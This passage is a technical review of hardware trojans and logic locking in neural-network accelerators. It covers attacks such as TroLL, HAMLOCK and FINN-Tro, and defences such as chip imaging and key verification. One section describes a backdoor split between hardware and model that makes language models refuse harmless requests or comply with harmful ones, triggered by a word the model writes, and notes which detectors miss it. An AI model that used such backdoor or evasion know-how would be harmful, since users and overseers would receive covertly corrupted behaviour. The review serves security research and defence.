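Real products may fall somewhere between these assumptions. On the evaluation board of the MiG-V, the locked commercial processor, the key is stored in flash memory that anyone can rewrite through a debugging port. The start-up software copies the key into the processor's registers at every restart. Reimann and colleagues expect products for high-security uses to restrict this access much more. They add that a designer can't lock the circuitry that loads the key, because it has to work before the chip is unlocked. That circuitry is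 therefore an obvious place for a hardware trojan that swaps keys.

A foundry gains little from using this attack on its own extra chips, since they don't yet contain an encryption key. If it sold them with a wrong locking key that corrupted most messages, the buyers would soon notice that nobody could decrypt what they sent. The more likely attacker is somebody who holds a device but isn't supposed to know its encryption key, such as a thief or the owner of a pay-TV decoder.

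Reimann and colleagues point out that their test for leaks could also treat a neural network's weights, rather than an encryption key, as the secret. A locked accelerator that keeps its weights confidential might therefore reveal them under a wrong locking key, but the researchers tested only cryptographic circuits.

### TroLL and the two halves of a lock

TroLL stands for "Trojans based on Logic Locking". Two of its four designers, Yuntao Liu and Ankur Srivastava, had worked on Strong Anti-SAT, and Srivastava had co-invented Anti-SAT. The designers start from the premise that all locks built to resist the SAT attack have two parts. A mutation unit makes the circuit wrong on a few input patterns, and a restore unit prevents or repairs the error when the key is correct.

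| Lock | Mutation unit | Restore unit |
|---|---|---|
| SARLock | Flips the output when the input equals the loaded key | Cancels the flip if the loaded key is correct |
| Anti-SAT | Uses half of the key to select one input pattern | Uses the other half to block the error if the two halves match |
| SFLL | Is built into the altered circuit, which is wrong on the protected pattern | Flips the output back when the input matches the key |

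Without a restore unit, the error is permanent. If a mutation unit corrupts the output only when eight particular input bits are 10110010, one random input in 256 would trigger it, and a longer pattern would occur even less often. This rarity protects these locks from the SAT attack, and it is also useful in the trigger of a hardware trojan.

Liu and colleagues see two further advantages for the attacker. First, many published trojans are triggered by a combination of signals that are already rare in the original circuit, and test programs search for such combinations. A mutation unit responds to its own pattern, which needn't be connected with those signals. Second, the attacker knows exactly which inputs activate the mutation unit. With a trigger made from rare internal signals, it is generally impractical to list all the inputs that activate it, so the trojan could go off unexpectedly.

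The resulting circuit itself isn't very new. A mutation unit with a fixed pattern is a hidden comparator that checks for one particular number, which is a textbook trojan. Liu and colleagues say that the finished trojan behaves identically whichever lock it comes from. They add the connection between the two fields and evidence that the standard tests work poorly on this kind of trigger.

The connection also weakens the hope that locking would hinder tampering by changing how often signals in a circuit switch. A foundry that adds its own comparator doesn't need an existing rare signal, so the comparator could work even in a locked design. The lock might still make it harder for the foundry to predict which tests the finished chip will face.

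### How well tests found TroLL

A foundry that receives a locked netlist can look for the secret in its gates, as Patnaik and colleagues did for 14 point-function locks. With TroLL, the foundry has changed the circuit, and the design house must look for the change with only its original netlist and the finished chip. It could find the change by recovering the chip's netlist and comparing the two, but Liu and colleagues consider recovery too slow and expensive for modern chips. They therefore studied methods that apply inputs to the chip and check its outputs.

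The TroLL simulations used three circuits: the DES cipher (about 6,500 gates), a 32-bit multiplier (about 10,600) and the SHA-256 hash function (about 51,000). They included 100 versions of TroLL for each circuit and each trigger length (8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 bits), as well as conventional trojans, some triggered by rare signals and others by randomly chosen ones. When triggered, the trojans flipped some of the circuit's outputs.

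The two standard methods generate tests that produce rare signals. Statistical test generation tries to make each rare signal occur many times. Maximal clique sampling looks for groups of rare signals that a single input can produce together. Liu and colleagues adapted both by adding tests based on what they knew about TroLL's triggers. They compared these methods with random inputs and with a version of the SAT attack. Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest detection rate on the three circuits.

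| Method | Conventional trojans | TroLL, 8 bits | 12 bits | 16 bits | 20 bits | 24 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical, standard | 83–100% | 38–100% | 5–62% | 0–8% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Clique sampling, standard | 100% | 27–55% | 0–15% | 0–1% | 0% | 0% |
| Statistical, adapted | 99–100% | 100% | 100% | 59–85% | 8–11% | 0–1% |
| Clique sampling, adapted | 100% | 100% | 99–100% | 34–45% | 4–6% | 0% |
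| SAT-based | 84–100% | 100% | 70–100% | 16–26% | 1–4% | 0–1% |
| Random inputs | 96–100% | 100% | 86–99% | 10–33% | 1–5% | 0% |

The standard methods for choosing test inputs did worse against TroLL than random inputs. They concentrate on inputs that produce rare signals, and TroLL's triggers are not among those inputs.

Random inputs also found at least 96% of the conventional trojans, whose triggers were evidently easy to hit. This makes the high detection rates for those trojans less impressive. The gap between nearly 100% and 0–8% partly reflects how rare the triggers were, not only the kind of trojan. A fairer comparison would match each conventional trojan with a version of TroLL that random inputs set off equally often.

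The adapted methods did clearly better than random inputs when triggers were 16 bits long, but the advantage disappeared at 24 bits, where no method found more than one trojan in 100. Liu and colleagues had also designed these tests around their own triggers, whereas a real design house might not know how an attacker chose a trigger.

The SAT-based method treats the suspicious chip as an oracle. It adds an imaginary trojan with an unknown trigger to the original netlist, and the solver finds inputs that would distinguish one possible trigger from another. If the chip's output matches the original design's, that input isn't a trigger. As with SARLock, each match rules out very few possible triggers, which probably explains why 48 hours of solving did no better overall than random inputs.

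The failure at 24 bits also depends on the number of tests. The results for random inputs are roughly what 7,000 to 26,000 inputs per circuit would produce. A 24-bit trigger has about 16.8 million combinations, so 50 million random inputs would find it about 95% of the time. That many tests may be practical for a small block with good test access. But an attacker could respond with a longer trigger, since each additional bit doubles the number of tests needed and adds only a little circuitry, and random testing is infeasible against a 64-bit trigger.

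Using design software, Liu and colleagues estimated that their trojans add little overhead in area, power and delay, especially in SHA-256, the largest circuit. They didn't make a chip or show that a foundry could fit the extra gates into a finished layout.

### How these attacks differ from a trojan key

| | Trojan key | Locking-enabled fault analysis | TroLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chip need a lock? | Yes | Yes | No |
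| Does the attacker alter the circuit? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the attacker load a wrong key? | Once, before selling the chip | Repeatedly, on a chip that holds a secret | No |
| What does the attacker gain? | Wrong answers for one class of inputs | The encryption key | Wrong outputs on a chosen pattern |
| Who is the likely attacker? | Foundry or dealer | Somebody who holds the device | Foundry |

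Key memory that can be written only once would stop the fault attack on a correctly unlocked chip. It wouldn't stop a trojan key, because the foundry's extra chips still have empty key memories when the foundry loads the wrong key. Controlling the key memory wouldn't affect TroLL, which has no key.

The trojan key and TroLL are nevertheless similar. A SARLock chip with a wrong key gives a wrong output when its input equals that key, so whoever loads the key also chooses the trigger. On that pattern, the chip behaves like one with a TroLL circuit. However, TroLL stores the pattern in the gates rather than the key memory, so someone with a good enough microscope could find it.

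A trojan key is also much easier to set off by accident, because its trigger is a whole class of pictures. TroLL's trigger is an exact combination of bits, which a buyer's ordinary test pictures might never produce.

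## Accelerator trojans that need no lock

A foundry with the full layout can add its own circuit to a chip, as with TroLL, and a malicious designer has even more freedom. A trojan key is therefore worth using only if it offers something that a changed circuit doesn't. In most respects it offers less, because its trigger is a whole class of inputs and the attacker has little control over which wrong answer the accelerator gives. Since 2024, several groups have built backdoors without these limits by changing the accelerator's circuit, the model or both.

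### A trojan programmed after delivery

An attacker who tampers with an accelerator usually doesn't know which network it will run. The chip's maker and the network's owner are often different companies, and the network may not exist when the chip goes into production. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2024) describes a trojan that avoids this problem because it does nothing until somebody programs it.

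The attacker adds the trojan circuit before or during manufacture. Later, somebody with access to a device in use copies its neural network, works out which few weights to change and gives the trojan the new values. The trojan then substitutes these values whenever the target network's weights enter the accelerator, but does not alter other networks. The weights stored in the device's memory never change.

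Warnecke and colleagues put the trojan into the Vitis AI DPU, a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, and ran it on a ZCU104, a board with a reprogrammable chip. They targeted VGG-16, an image-classification network, which was trained to recognize German traffic signs. The trojan made the network classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign when the image contained a square patch covering 6.25% of it.

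| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights replaced | 30 |
| Success rate when the patch was present | 78.15% |
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | About 94%, the same as without the trojan |
| Added circuitry | 0.24% |
| Added running time | None |

The 30 weights make up about 0.069% of the network's final layer, which has about 44,000 weights. The paper gives this figure as their share of all the model's parameters, but the whole network has millions, so the true share is far smaller.

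Rounding the weights to eight bits for the accelerator lowered accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%. The trojan caused no visible further loss, unlike the trojan keys that Xu and colleagues found.

Rounding also made the attack less reliable. Changing seven weights was enough for a 90% success rate before rounding, but changing 100 gave only about 83% afterwards. Smaller patches require more changed weights, all of which the trojan has to store. With a patch covering 1% of the picture, the attack needed 617 changed weights before rounding.

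The attacker doesn't need the training data. Warnecke and colleagues calculated the changes from 30 photographs they took of stop signs in their own city. In software tests on three other networks, they also simulated an update by training each network further for 20 passes through a set of pictures. The backdoors still worked 79% to 92% of the time.

This is strong evidence, because the trojan ran in a commercial design on a real board. But the team loaded the new weights by rewriting the chip's configuration, which is possible only on a reprogrammable chip. A chip with fixed circuitry would need a hidden way to load them, which the team didn't build. The trojan also recognised the network by where its weights were stored in memory. Warnecke and colleagues point out that an owner could stop the substitution by changing the order in which the weights reach the accelerator, although this wouldn't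 reveal the trojan.

The usual checks on a model don't catch these trojans, because the weights match their checksum and a backdoor scanner examines a clean network. The owner could run the same rounded network in software and compare its answers with the chip's, but the two would disagree only on pictures that trigger the backdoor. If the designer or a supplier of bought-in blocks added the trojan, there is no clean design to compare the chip with.

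The main obstacle for the attacker is that they need access at two separate times. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that a car's trojan could receive its weights during a routine inspection or through a remote update, and that an attacker could put the circuit in every car but program it only in selected ones. They consider this realistic for states and large companies. Different people could carry out the two steps without knowing the details of each other's work.

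### A backdoor split between the model and the chip

*HAMLOCK*, which appeared in 2025 and at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, describes an attack that needs both a changed model and a changed chip. The model detects the trigger, and the chip produces the wrong answer. On any other chip, the changed model correctly classifies even pictures that contain the trigger.

Suppose one neuron never exceeds 6 on ordinary pictures, but the attacker has adjusted it to output 40 when a picture contains a small patch. The rest of the network hardly uses this neuron, so on a normal chip the 40 makes no difference. The altered chip contains a circuit that detects such a high value and adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen class. The circuit can be tiny because it only checks one number and doesn't have to recognise the patch.

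HAMLOCK tested this with one adjusted neuron and with three neurons, in different layers, that all had to respond. The trigger was a 3×3-pixel patch. The ranges in the table cover the different networks and versions of the attack.

| Test pictures | Largest loss of accuracy, in points | Success without the altered chip | Success with it, one neuron | Success with it, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
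| MNIST digits | 0.4 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| German traffic signs | 1.0 | 0–0.2% | 100% | 96.8–97.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 1.8 | 0.5–0.6% | 100% | 93.6–96.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 2.8 | 0.1% | 100% | 93.0–97.0% |

The attacker needs few pictures to prepare the model. On CIFAR10, the three-neuron version succeeded 70% of the time when prepared with five pictures and 98% of the time with 500. Further training by the owner didn't remove the backdoor, because the model gives correct answers to triggered pictures and training has nothing to correct. After that training, the one-neuron version still worked every time, and the three-neuron version worked at least 89.5% of the time.

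Two well-known scanners for backdoored models, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, missed every HAMLOCK model, but they also missed every model with DFBA, a conventional backdoor used for comparison. The results for IBD-PSC and TED, which look for triggered pictures instead of backdoored models, are stronger evidence that HAMLOCK is hard to detect. Both detectors caught between 81% and 100% of DFBA's triggered pictures but did no better than guessing on HAMLOCK's.

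All four of these tests examined the model without the altered chip. A buyer would care more about tests of the two together, since that is where the wrong answers appear. The team tried STRIP and BBCaL, which need only the system's inputs and outputs, and both did little better than guessing. But they did about as badly on DFBA, so they may just be poor detectors. It is still unknown whether a good test of the complete system would find HAMLOCK.

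The hardware evidence is thinner. The team described the circuit in code and used design software to estimate its size and power for an older, 45-nanometre manufacturing process, but didn't make a chip. The circuit added at most 0.10% to the area of three accelerator designs. It added at most 0.05% to the power of two of them and up to 3.4% to that of the third, an unusually small design. The circuit also reads 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent very large values. Many small accelerators use eight-bit numbers, whose narrow range might leave less room for a neuron's value to stand out.

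An attacker who controls both halves of the system can make the trigger very specific. In one test, the chip reacted every time two patches appeared in different corners of the picture, and never when only one was present. The chip could also include a counter that keeps the backdoor inactive until the device has been in use for months. Testing before delivery would then miss the backdoor, no matter how many pictures with the trigger were used.

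The attack requires a supplier who handles both the model and the chip. HAMLOCK's threat model covers a customer who hands over a model for installation on custom hardware. A customer who trained the model still has the original weights and could detect the change by comparing them with the installed ones, but HAMLOCK considers this comparison practically impossible once the weights are inside the device. A customer who downloaded the model from a public site may have received the altered version, and would then have no clean original to compare.

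### The same split in language models

The hardware part of HAMLOCK is too simple for a language model. Raising the score of one class is enough to misclassify a picture, but always raising the score of one word would produce gibberish. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, November 2026) puts more of the attack in the model. The altered weights contain the malicious behaviour, which appears only after the chip writes a few abnormal values into the model's internal calculations. Four of HAMLOCK's five researchers worked on this paper.

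They tried to make models refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones, or speak badly of a chosen topic. Across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the attack succeeded between 82% and 99.9% of the time with the altered chip, and at most 9.4% without it. It also worked on a model with 70 billion weights. There were some false alarms, with Qwen2.5-3B refusing about 5% of harmless requests that didn't contain the trigger when it ran on the altered chip, compared with under 2% without it.

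The trigger can also appear in the model's output. In one version, the chip reacts when the model writes a certain name, so a filter on users' prompts would not detect it. This worked more than 99% of the time on two models. In a harder test with "OpenAI" as the trigger, it worked 76% of the time, and the chip never reacted to the names of similar organisations.

Several detectors that easily caught a conventional backdoor missed this one when they examined the model alone. BEAT, which tests a running system for harmful compliance, caught at least 93% of the triggered requests when the model's behaviour changed from the start of its answer, but at most 12% when the change came 32 tokens (short pieces of text) later.

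Amgain and colleagues report that the circuit added only 4 look-up tables and 6 flip-flops, which store one bit each, to a design with about 233,000 look-up tables. The look-up table figure is hard to believe because the circuit has to compare pairs of 32-bit numbers. Each comparison involves 64 bits, but four of this chip's six-input tables can read at most 24. The reported figure is the difference between the design's totals with and without the circuit, and the design software may have saved tables elsewhere. The circuit itself probably uses more than four tables, although even 200 would be less than 0.1% of the design's total.

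The hardware figures and the success rates also come from different systems. Amgain and colleagues added the circuit to an accelerator for a toy model with 260,000 weights, thousands of times smaller than the models in the attack. Simulations confirmed that the circuit changed the intended values, but the researchers say this doesn't demonstrate a successful attack. The experiments therefore show that the split works in principle, but the hardware overhead for a full-sized accelerator remains unknown.

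### Tampered compilers and ordinary processors

The attacker doesn't have to be a chip company. FINN is an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into a circuit for a reprogrammable chip. *FINN-Tro* (September 2026) describes an attack in which somebody who controls a copy of the compiler makes it add a trojan to the circuit for the network's last layer. The attack doesn't change the owner's network or its weights.

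A counter triggers this trojan, regardless of what the input images show. The researchers tested six versions on a PYNQ-Z1 board, with one network for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR10. Some versions interfered with every fifth image and others with every image from the fifth onwards. Accuracy fell by between 0.9 and 82.84 percentage points. The most damaging version gave the same answer for every image once triggered, which reduced accuracy on the digits from 92.96% to 10.12%.

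FINN's own verification missed the trojan because it checks one input at a time and resets the circuit before each check, so the counter never reaches five. Almost any longer test would have exposed the worst version. An attacker could choose a much higher count, but would still have little control over which images the chip misclassified. The trojan also increased look-up table use by up to 6.71%, more than the other circuits described here, though both networks were small.

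An attacker can make a backdoor depend on the hardware without tampering with it. Processors round their results after each addition, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total, and different processors add in different orders. For example, adding up 10,000 copies of 0.01 squared should give exactly 1, but an Nvidia A100 processor gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905.

Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, used such differences to build an attack. They adjusted a network so that two classes were almost tied on one chosen picture and rounding determined which class the network chose. The network then classified the picture correctly on one processor and wrongly on another. This worked more than 94% of the time with three image networks and nearly every pairing of five Nvidia set-ups. The exception was a pair of set-ups that gave bit-for-bit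 identical results for one of the networks.

The trigger is a single picture on a particular type of processor. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. But the attacker has to choose the picture in advance. The success rate stayed above 50% with up to four unrelated pictures in the same network, and the method was ineffective with more. After a single step of further training, at most 6% of the backdoors still worked.

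Möller and colleagues tested only floating-point arithmetic. Integers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the register, so an accelerator that uses only integers should be largely immune. For other systems, their result means that an owner who checks a downloaded model on a development machine can't assume it will behave the same way on production processors.

### What a trojan key adds

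| Attack | Who must be malicious | Circuit altered? | Model altered? | Trigger | Shown on hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan key (Xu and colleagues) | Foundry, or whoever loads the key | No | No | A whole class of inputs | No, only in software |
| Programmable trojan (Warnecke and colleagues) | Somebody in design or manufacture, and somebody with later access to the device | Yes | Only inside the chip | A patch on a stop sign | Yes, on a reprogrammable chip |
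| *HAMLOCK* | Supplier of the chip who also handles the model | Yes | Yes, slightly | A patch of nine pixels, or a combination of patches | No, only a circuit design |
| Language-model attack (Amgain and colleagues) | Supplier of the chip who also handles the model | Yes | Yes | A chosen word or name | No, only a simulated circuit |
| *FINN-Tro* | Somebody who controls the compiler | Yes | No | A count of inputs | Yes, on a reprogrammable chip |
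| Rounding differences (Möller and colleagues) | Supplier of the model | No | Yes | One chosen picture on one type of processor | Yes, on ordinary processors |

The trojan key has one of the broadest triggers in the table and some of the weakest evidence behind it. It is also the only attack that changes neither the circuit nor the model, so the chip's layout is exactly what the designer ordered. This is an inference from how the attack works, and nobody has tested how much an unchanged layout would help an attacker in practice.

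A trojan key could help a foundry in two ways. First, honest and sabotaged chips can come from the same wafer. An added circuit has to be in the masks, so to sabotage only the extra chips, the foundry would need a second version of at least some masks. If it used altered masks for the whole order, the design house might find the circuit in the chips it receives. Second, the foundry can wait to choose the key until the chips are finished and it knows which network they will run. In this respect a trojan key resembles the programmable trojan in *Evil from Within*, except that the designer has already supplied the programmable part, which is the lock.

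A trojan key also allows sabotage by companies that can't change the circuit. A test facility or dealer that loads keys could install one, but it would need the netlist, or help from somebody who has it, to find a suitable key.

The advantage disappears if nobody would inspect the layout, and most buyers of cheap chips from unauthorised dealers probably wouldn't. Against such buyers, a foundry that can afford extra masks would do better to add a circuit, which allows a narrower trigger and a chosen wrong answer. A trojan key still leaves physical evidence, because the wrong bits remain in the chip's key memory. The design house knows the correct key and would notice the difference if it could read those bits.

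## Testing and inspecting a finished accelerator

A buyer normally can't read a chip's key memory, so the buyer has to look for signs of a trojan key in the chip's behavior. Other checks examine the gates, the key as it enters the chip, or the design files before manufacture.

| Check | Could it reveal a trojan key? | Could it reveal a changed circuit? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs with software | Yes, if the test pictures include the trigger class | Only if a test input sets off the trojan | The network's weights |
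| Measuring power and similar signals | Doubtful | Sometimes | A chip known to be good |
| Photographing the gates | No | Usually | The layout, and a chip to destroy |
| Checking the loaded key | Yes, if the checking circuit is intact | No | Extra circuitry, or help from the design house |
| Analysing the design files | No | Only if somebody changed the circuit before manufacture | Source code or netlist |

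### Comparing the chip with software

The simplest test is to run the same network in software on a trusted computer, give it and the chip the same pictures, and look for different answers. Suppose the chip deviates on a fraction $p$ of inputs. One random picture misses the deviation with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent pictures all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one deviation, the buyer sets this to 0.05:

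$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The trojan keys for ResNeXt29 lowered accuracy on the trigger class by an average of 74 percentage points, so on average at least 74% of the answers in that class changed. If the ten classes are equally common, that is at least 7.4% of all pictures, and testing 39 random pictures gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed answer. If changed answers in the other classes also count, 43 pictures would give the same chance for any of the six untargeted keys that Xu and colleagues report.

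If a buyer tests $n$ pictures and sees no deviation, they can be 95% confident that $p$, the fraction of inputs affected, is below about $3/n$. A clean result on CIFAR10's 10,000 test pictures would therefore put $p$ below 0.03%. To have a 95% chance of detecting a deviation that affects one input in a million, the buyer would need about three million pictures. The pictures don't need labels, because the software supplies the expected answers. An accelerator that processes 1,000 pictures a second would finish the test in 50 minutes, but collecting three million varied pictures is harder.

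This confidence applies only to pictures like those in the test. HAMLOCK's trigger is a small patch that ordinary pictures don't contain, so the buyer could test millions of them without detecting the backdoor. No test method reliably found long TroLL triggers either.

The buyer needs the network's weights for this test, and may not be able to get them from a camera sold with its network already loaded. Another chip of the same model could serve as the reference, but only if it holds the correct key. Two chips from the same unauthorised dealer might give identical outputs because both hold the same trojan key.

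### Testing each class separately

A buyer without a reference can still compare the chip's answers with the pictures' true labels, but this takes more pictures because an uncompromised network also makes mistakes. If the network should be right 95% of the time and the trojan key lowers its accuracy to 87%, the buyer needs about 130 labelled pictures to tell the two apart with a 5% risk of error in either direction.

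With 1,000 equally common classes, average accuracy is nearly useless for detecting that a network fails on one of them, because that failure lowers the average by at most 0.1 percentage points. For a network that is right 80% of the time, a test on 10,000 random pictures has a standard error of 0.4 points, so the drop would not stand out from the ordinary variation between test sets.

Measuring accuracy separately for each class shows the loss directly. If a key changes 74% of the answers in one class, a buyer who can compare the accelerator's answers with a software reference has a 98% chance of detecting the change with three pictures from that class. Testing three pictures per class takes 30 pictures for ten classes and 3,000 for 1,000. Testing by class helps most when the trigger class is rare. If a certain road sign appears in one picture in 10,000, a buyer who samples ordinary traffic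 needs about 40,000 pictures, but a buyer who looks for photographs of every sign needs only three of that one.

Three labelled pictures per class would not be enough without the reference. A healthy network with 95% accuracy and errors spread evenly over 1,000 classes would get at least two of the three pictures wrong in about seven classes, and the buyer would have to retest those classes with more pictures.

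### Comparing every bit

The buyer can also compare the scores behind the answers, which can reveal errors that leave the answers unchanged. In the invented example of a locked neuron, an error that flips the bit worth one quarter adds 0.1 to class B's score, but the chip still picks class C.

The buyer can compare the accelerator's output with the software's bit for bit if the accelerator calculates with integers and its maker publishes the rules for rounding and overflow. The software can then follow the same rules, and any differing bit means that something is wrong. With floating-point numbers, the order of additions can change the last digits, so the buyer has to allow small differences. The errors Xu and colleagues simulated were large and should usually exceed this allowance unless later layers shrink them.

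Comparing scores also redefines $p$ as the fraction of inputs for which the error reaches the output, whether or not it changes the answer. Suppose a wrong key corrupts one of a neuron's 256 possible values, all 256 occur equally often, and every error affects a score. Then 766 random pictures give a 95% chance of detecting the wrong key.

A buyer who can load any network could also write one purely for testing. Its weights would make each hardware neuron step through all 256 values while the software checks the results. For a multiplier with two eight-bit inputs, the test would cover all 65,536 pairs. This would catch any wrong key that corrupts such a circuit, whichever class the attacker targeted. It would fail against a lock that compares 64 bits at once, because there are too many combinations to try. A lock that resists the SAT attack is therefore also hard to test exhaustively.

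Nobody appears to have tried either kind of comparison on a chip with a trojan key. But a wrong key causes the same errors every time, which helps the tester, whereas a trojan with a counter could cause no errors until the test is over.

### Looking for changed gates

An added circuit uses some power even when its trigger is absent, so testers can look for one by comparing a chip's electrical signals with those of a chip known to be good. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), this comparison typically fails if the trojan is more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the original design. A trojan key adds no circuitry, so testers could detect only the effects of the different key bits. Finding a good chip for comparison is also difficult if the foundry made all the chips.

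The alternative is to photograph the gates and compare them with the layout. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) did this for four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They removed the silicon from the back of each chip by milling and etching, then photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software aligned the pictures with the layout and checked every standard cell.

The chips had already been made, so nobody could add trojans to them. Instead, one researcher changed the layout files and the others searched for the differences without knowing where they were, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Each chip differed from its layout in ten places. In four of them, the chip contained a working cell where the layout showed only filler, and in the other six it contained a different cell from the one in the layout.

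The search found 37 of the 40 differences. It found all 16 added cells, with 21 false alarms, and missed three replaced cells on the chip with the smallest features. Dorschel and colleagues later used a new method to search the same pictures for the replaced cells and found all 24.

| Process | Cells on the chip | Imaging time | Replaced cells found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
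|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method compares the positions of vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in the pictures. It lines up 50 examples of each type of cell and keeps only the dots that appear in most of them, which removes the effects of dust and noise. It then checks whether another type of cell would fit a suspicious spot better than the one in the layout. At 65 nm it misidentified bright flaws in the pictures as vias, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend combining it with the older method, which compares whole pictures of cells.

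### Gates that look the same

The 2023 team chose the changes at random, but a real attacker would choose more carefully. Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns in three of the four cell libraries. The 28 nm library had five such pairs, most of them an inverter and a buffer, which passes its signal on unchanged. At 90 nm the pair was an XOR and an XNOR gate, and at 40 nm it was a cell that supplies a constant 1 and one that supplies a constant 0. The 65 nm library had no perfect match, but its closest pairs, again XOR and XNOR gates, shared about 97% of their vias.

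A sharper microscope wouldn't distinguish the two members of an identical pair, because their visible patterns are the same. Methods that show the silicon's doping might, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be expensive and difficult to use on a whole chip.

To show the danger, researchers altered two layouts of the Ibex processor, though they didn't manufacture the chips. Two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor run every program with the highest privileges. A test program that tried to read protected memory would expose the change immediately, so for this trojan a simple functional test would work better than inspecting the chip under a microscope.

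Designers can prevent such swaps with little overhead by not using cells that have a lookalike. An attacker could still insert one of these cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. At 28 nm, this meant excluding nine types of cell, which increased the Ibex design's area by 0.013% and its power by 0.022%, and reduced its speed by 0.047%.

The XOR and XNOR pairs matter especially for logic locking because many locks use them as key gates. Swapping one for the other has the same effect as flipping the key bit. A foundry could therefore swap the gate for each bit where the correct key and a trojan key differ, then load the correct key and still get the trojan key's errors. In the 90 nm library, some of these swaps would be invisible in the pictures. This attack is inferred from how the gates work, and nobody appears to have tried it on an accelerator. Unlike an ordinary trojan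 key, it would require altered masks.

### Why pictures don't show a trojan key

A chip with an ordinary trojan key would pass even a perfect comparison of its gates with the layout. The layout specifies the memory that holds the key but not the bits stored there, so an inspector has no reference for checking those bits. The inspector would also have to extract the key from memory designed to resist extraction.

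Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a few chips from each delivery. Sampling works reasonably well for detecting a changed circuit, because every chip made with the same masks has the same change. But a foundry loads keys chip by chip, so finding the correct key in the sampled chips does not show that the others have it.

Imaging a large accelerator with this equipment would also take too long. The 28 nm chip took 36 hours for slightly less than one square millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would take more than three years to image a chip of 800 square millimetres, about the size of the largest data-centre accelerators. Newer chips also have smaller features, which require finer images.

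X-rays can show the inside of a chip without removing its layers. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes three-dimensional images of a commercial chip, published in 2024, with a resolution of 4 nanometres. But the researchers first had to cut a sample less than five micrometres wide out of the chip. Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, although a stronger beam could in theory reduce this to one hour. A related method can examine a flat chip without cutting out a sample, and the institute's researchers used it on a 16 nm chip with a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. Both methods require a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays.

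### Making the chip check its key

The chip itself could reject a wrong key. Many devices already verify their software cryptographically at start-up, and similar circuitry could verify a locking key. The two designs below are suggestions, since nobody appears to have published either as a defence against trojan keys.

In the first, the designer wires a digest of the correct key into the chip. A digest is a short fingerprint that is easy to calculate from the key but practically impossible to turn back into it. At every start, the chip calculates the digest of the loaded key and stays off if the two don't match. If the wired-in digest were 7C3A and a trojan key gave 19E0, the chip would refuse to run. (A real digest would be much longer.)

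This check could also help the foundry steal the correct key, because the foundry can read the digest from the layout and use it to test guesses without an unlocked chip. Suppose an attack on the netlist has produced a 128-bit key with 13 wrong bits, and the foundry doesn't know which bits they are. That leaves about $2 \times 10^{17}$ possible keys, and without the digest the foundry couldn't tell which was right. With the digest, 1,000 computers that each test a billion keys a second could try them all in about two and a half days.

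In the second design, the design house signs the key together with the chip's identity number, and the chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry. The foundry can't sign a trojan key because it doesn't have the private signing key. It also can't reuse the signature for chip 17 on chip 18, so the check would also stop it from unlocking any extra chips.

EPIC is the existing scheme closest to this, because each chip accepts only a key that the design's owner has encrypted for it. The signature proves who chose the key, which encryption alone doesn't do. Without the signature, anybody who knew a chip's public key could encrypt a trojan key that the chip would accept.

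Neither design is safe from a foundry that alters the checking circuit. One changed connection could make the circuit report a match every time, and the foundry could also replace the digest or the public key with its own. *Two Countermeasures* makes the same objection to every method that relies on extra detection circuitry.

The key check would still make the attack harder. To disable it, a foundry would have to alter the masks, leaving a change that an inspector could find with a microscope. Key checks and imaging are much stronger together than either is alone, provided that no cell in the checking circuit looks identical to another type of cell.

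For some locks, the design house could test a suspicious chip without extra circuitry. For SFLL with one protected pattern, querying that pattern once through the scan chain would expose any wrong key. For Strong Anti-SAT, the design house would query the few critical inputs. It would have to run these tests itself and keep the inputs secret, because they would also help an attacker find the correct key. SARLock has no comparably short test.

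### Leaving no room for a trojan

*TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses logic locking to prevent trojans instead of looking for them afterwards. To add a trojan, a foundry needs empty space between the standard cells, unused tracks for the wires, and parts of the chip that can become slightly slower without causing errors. Some trojans need very little space, and one known design, A2, may fit into 20 placement sites, the narrow slots into which designers put cells.

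TroLLoc fills the empty space with key gates. A foundry can't safely remove a key gate because it doesn't know the key bit, and so doesn't know what the remaining circuit should do. It would have to break the lock before adding a trojan. If designers instead filled the space with cells that do nothing, the foundry could remove them without affecting the chip.

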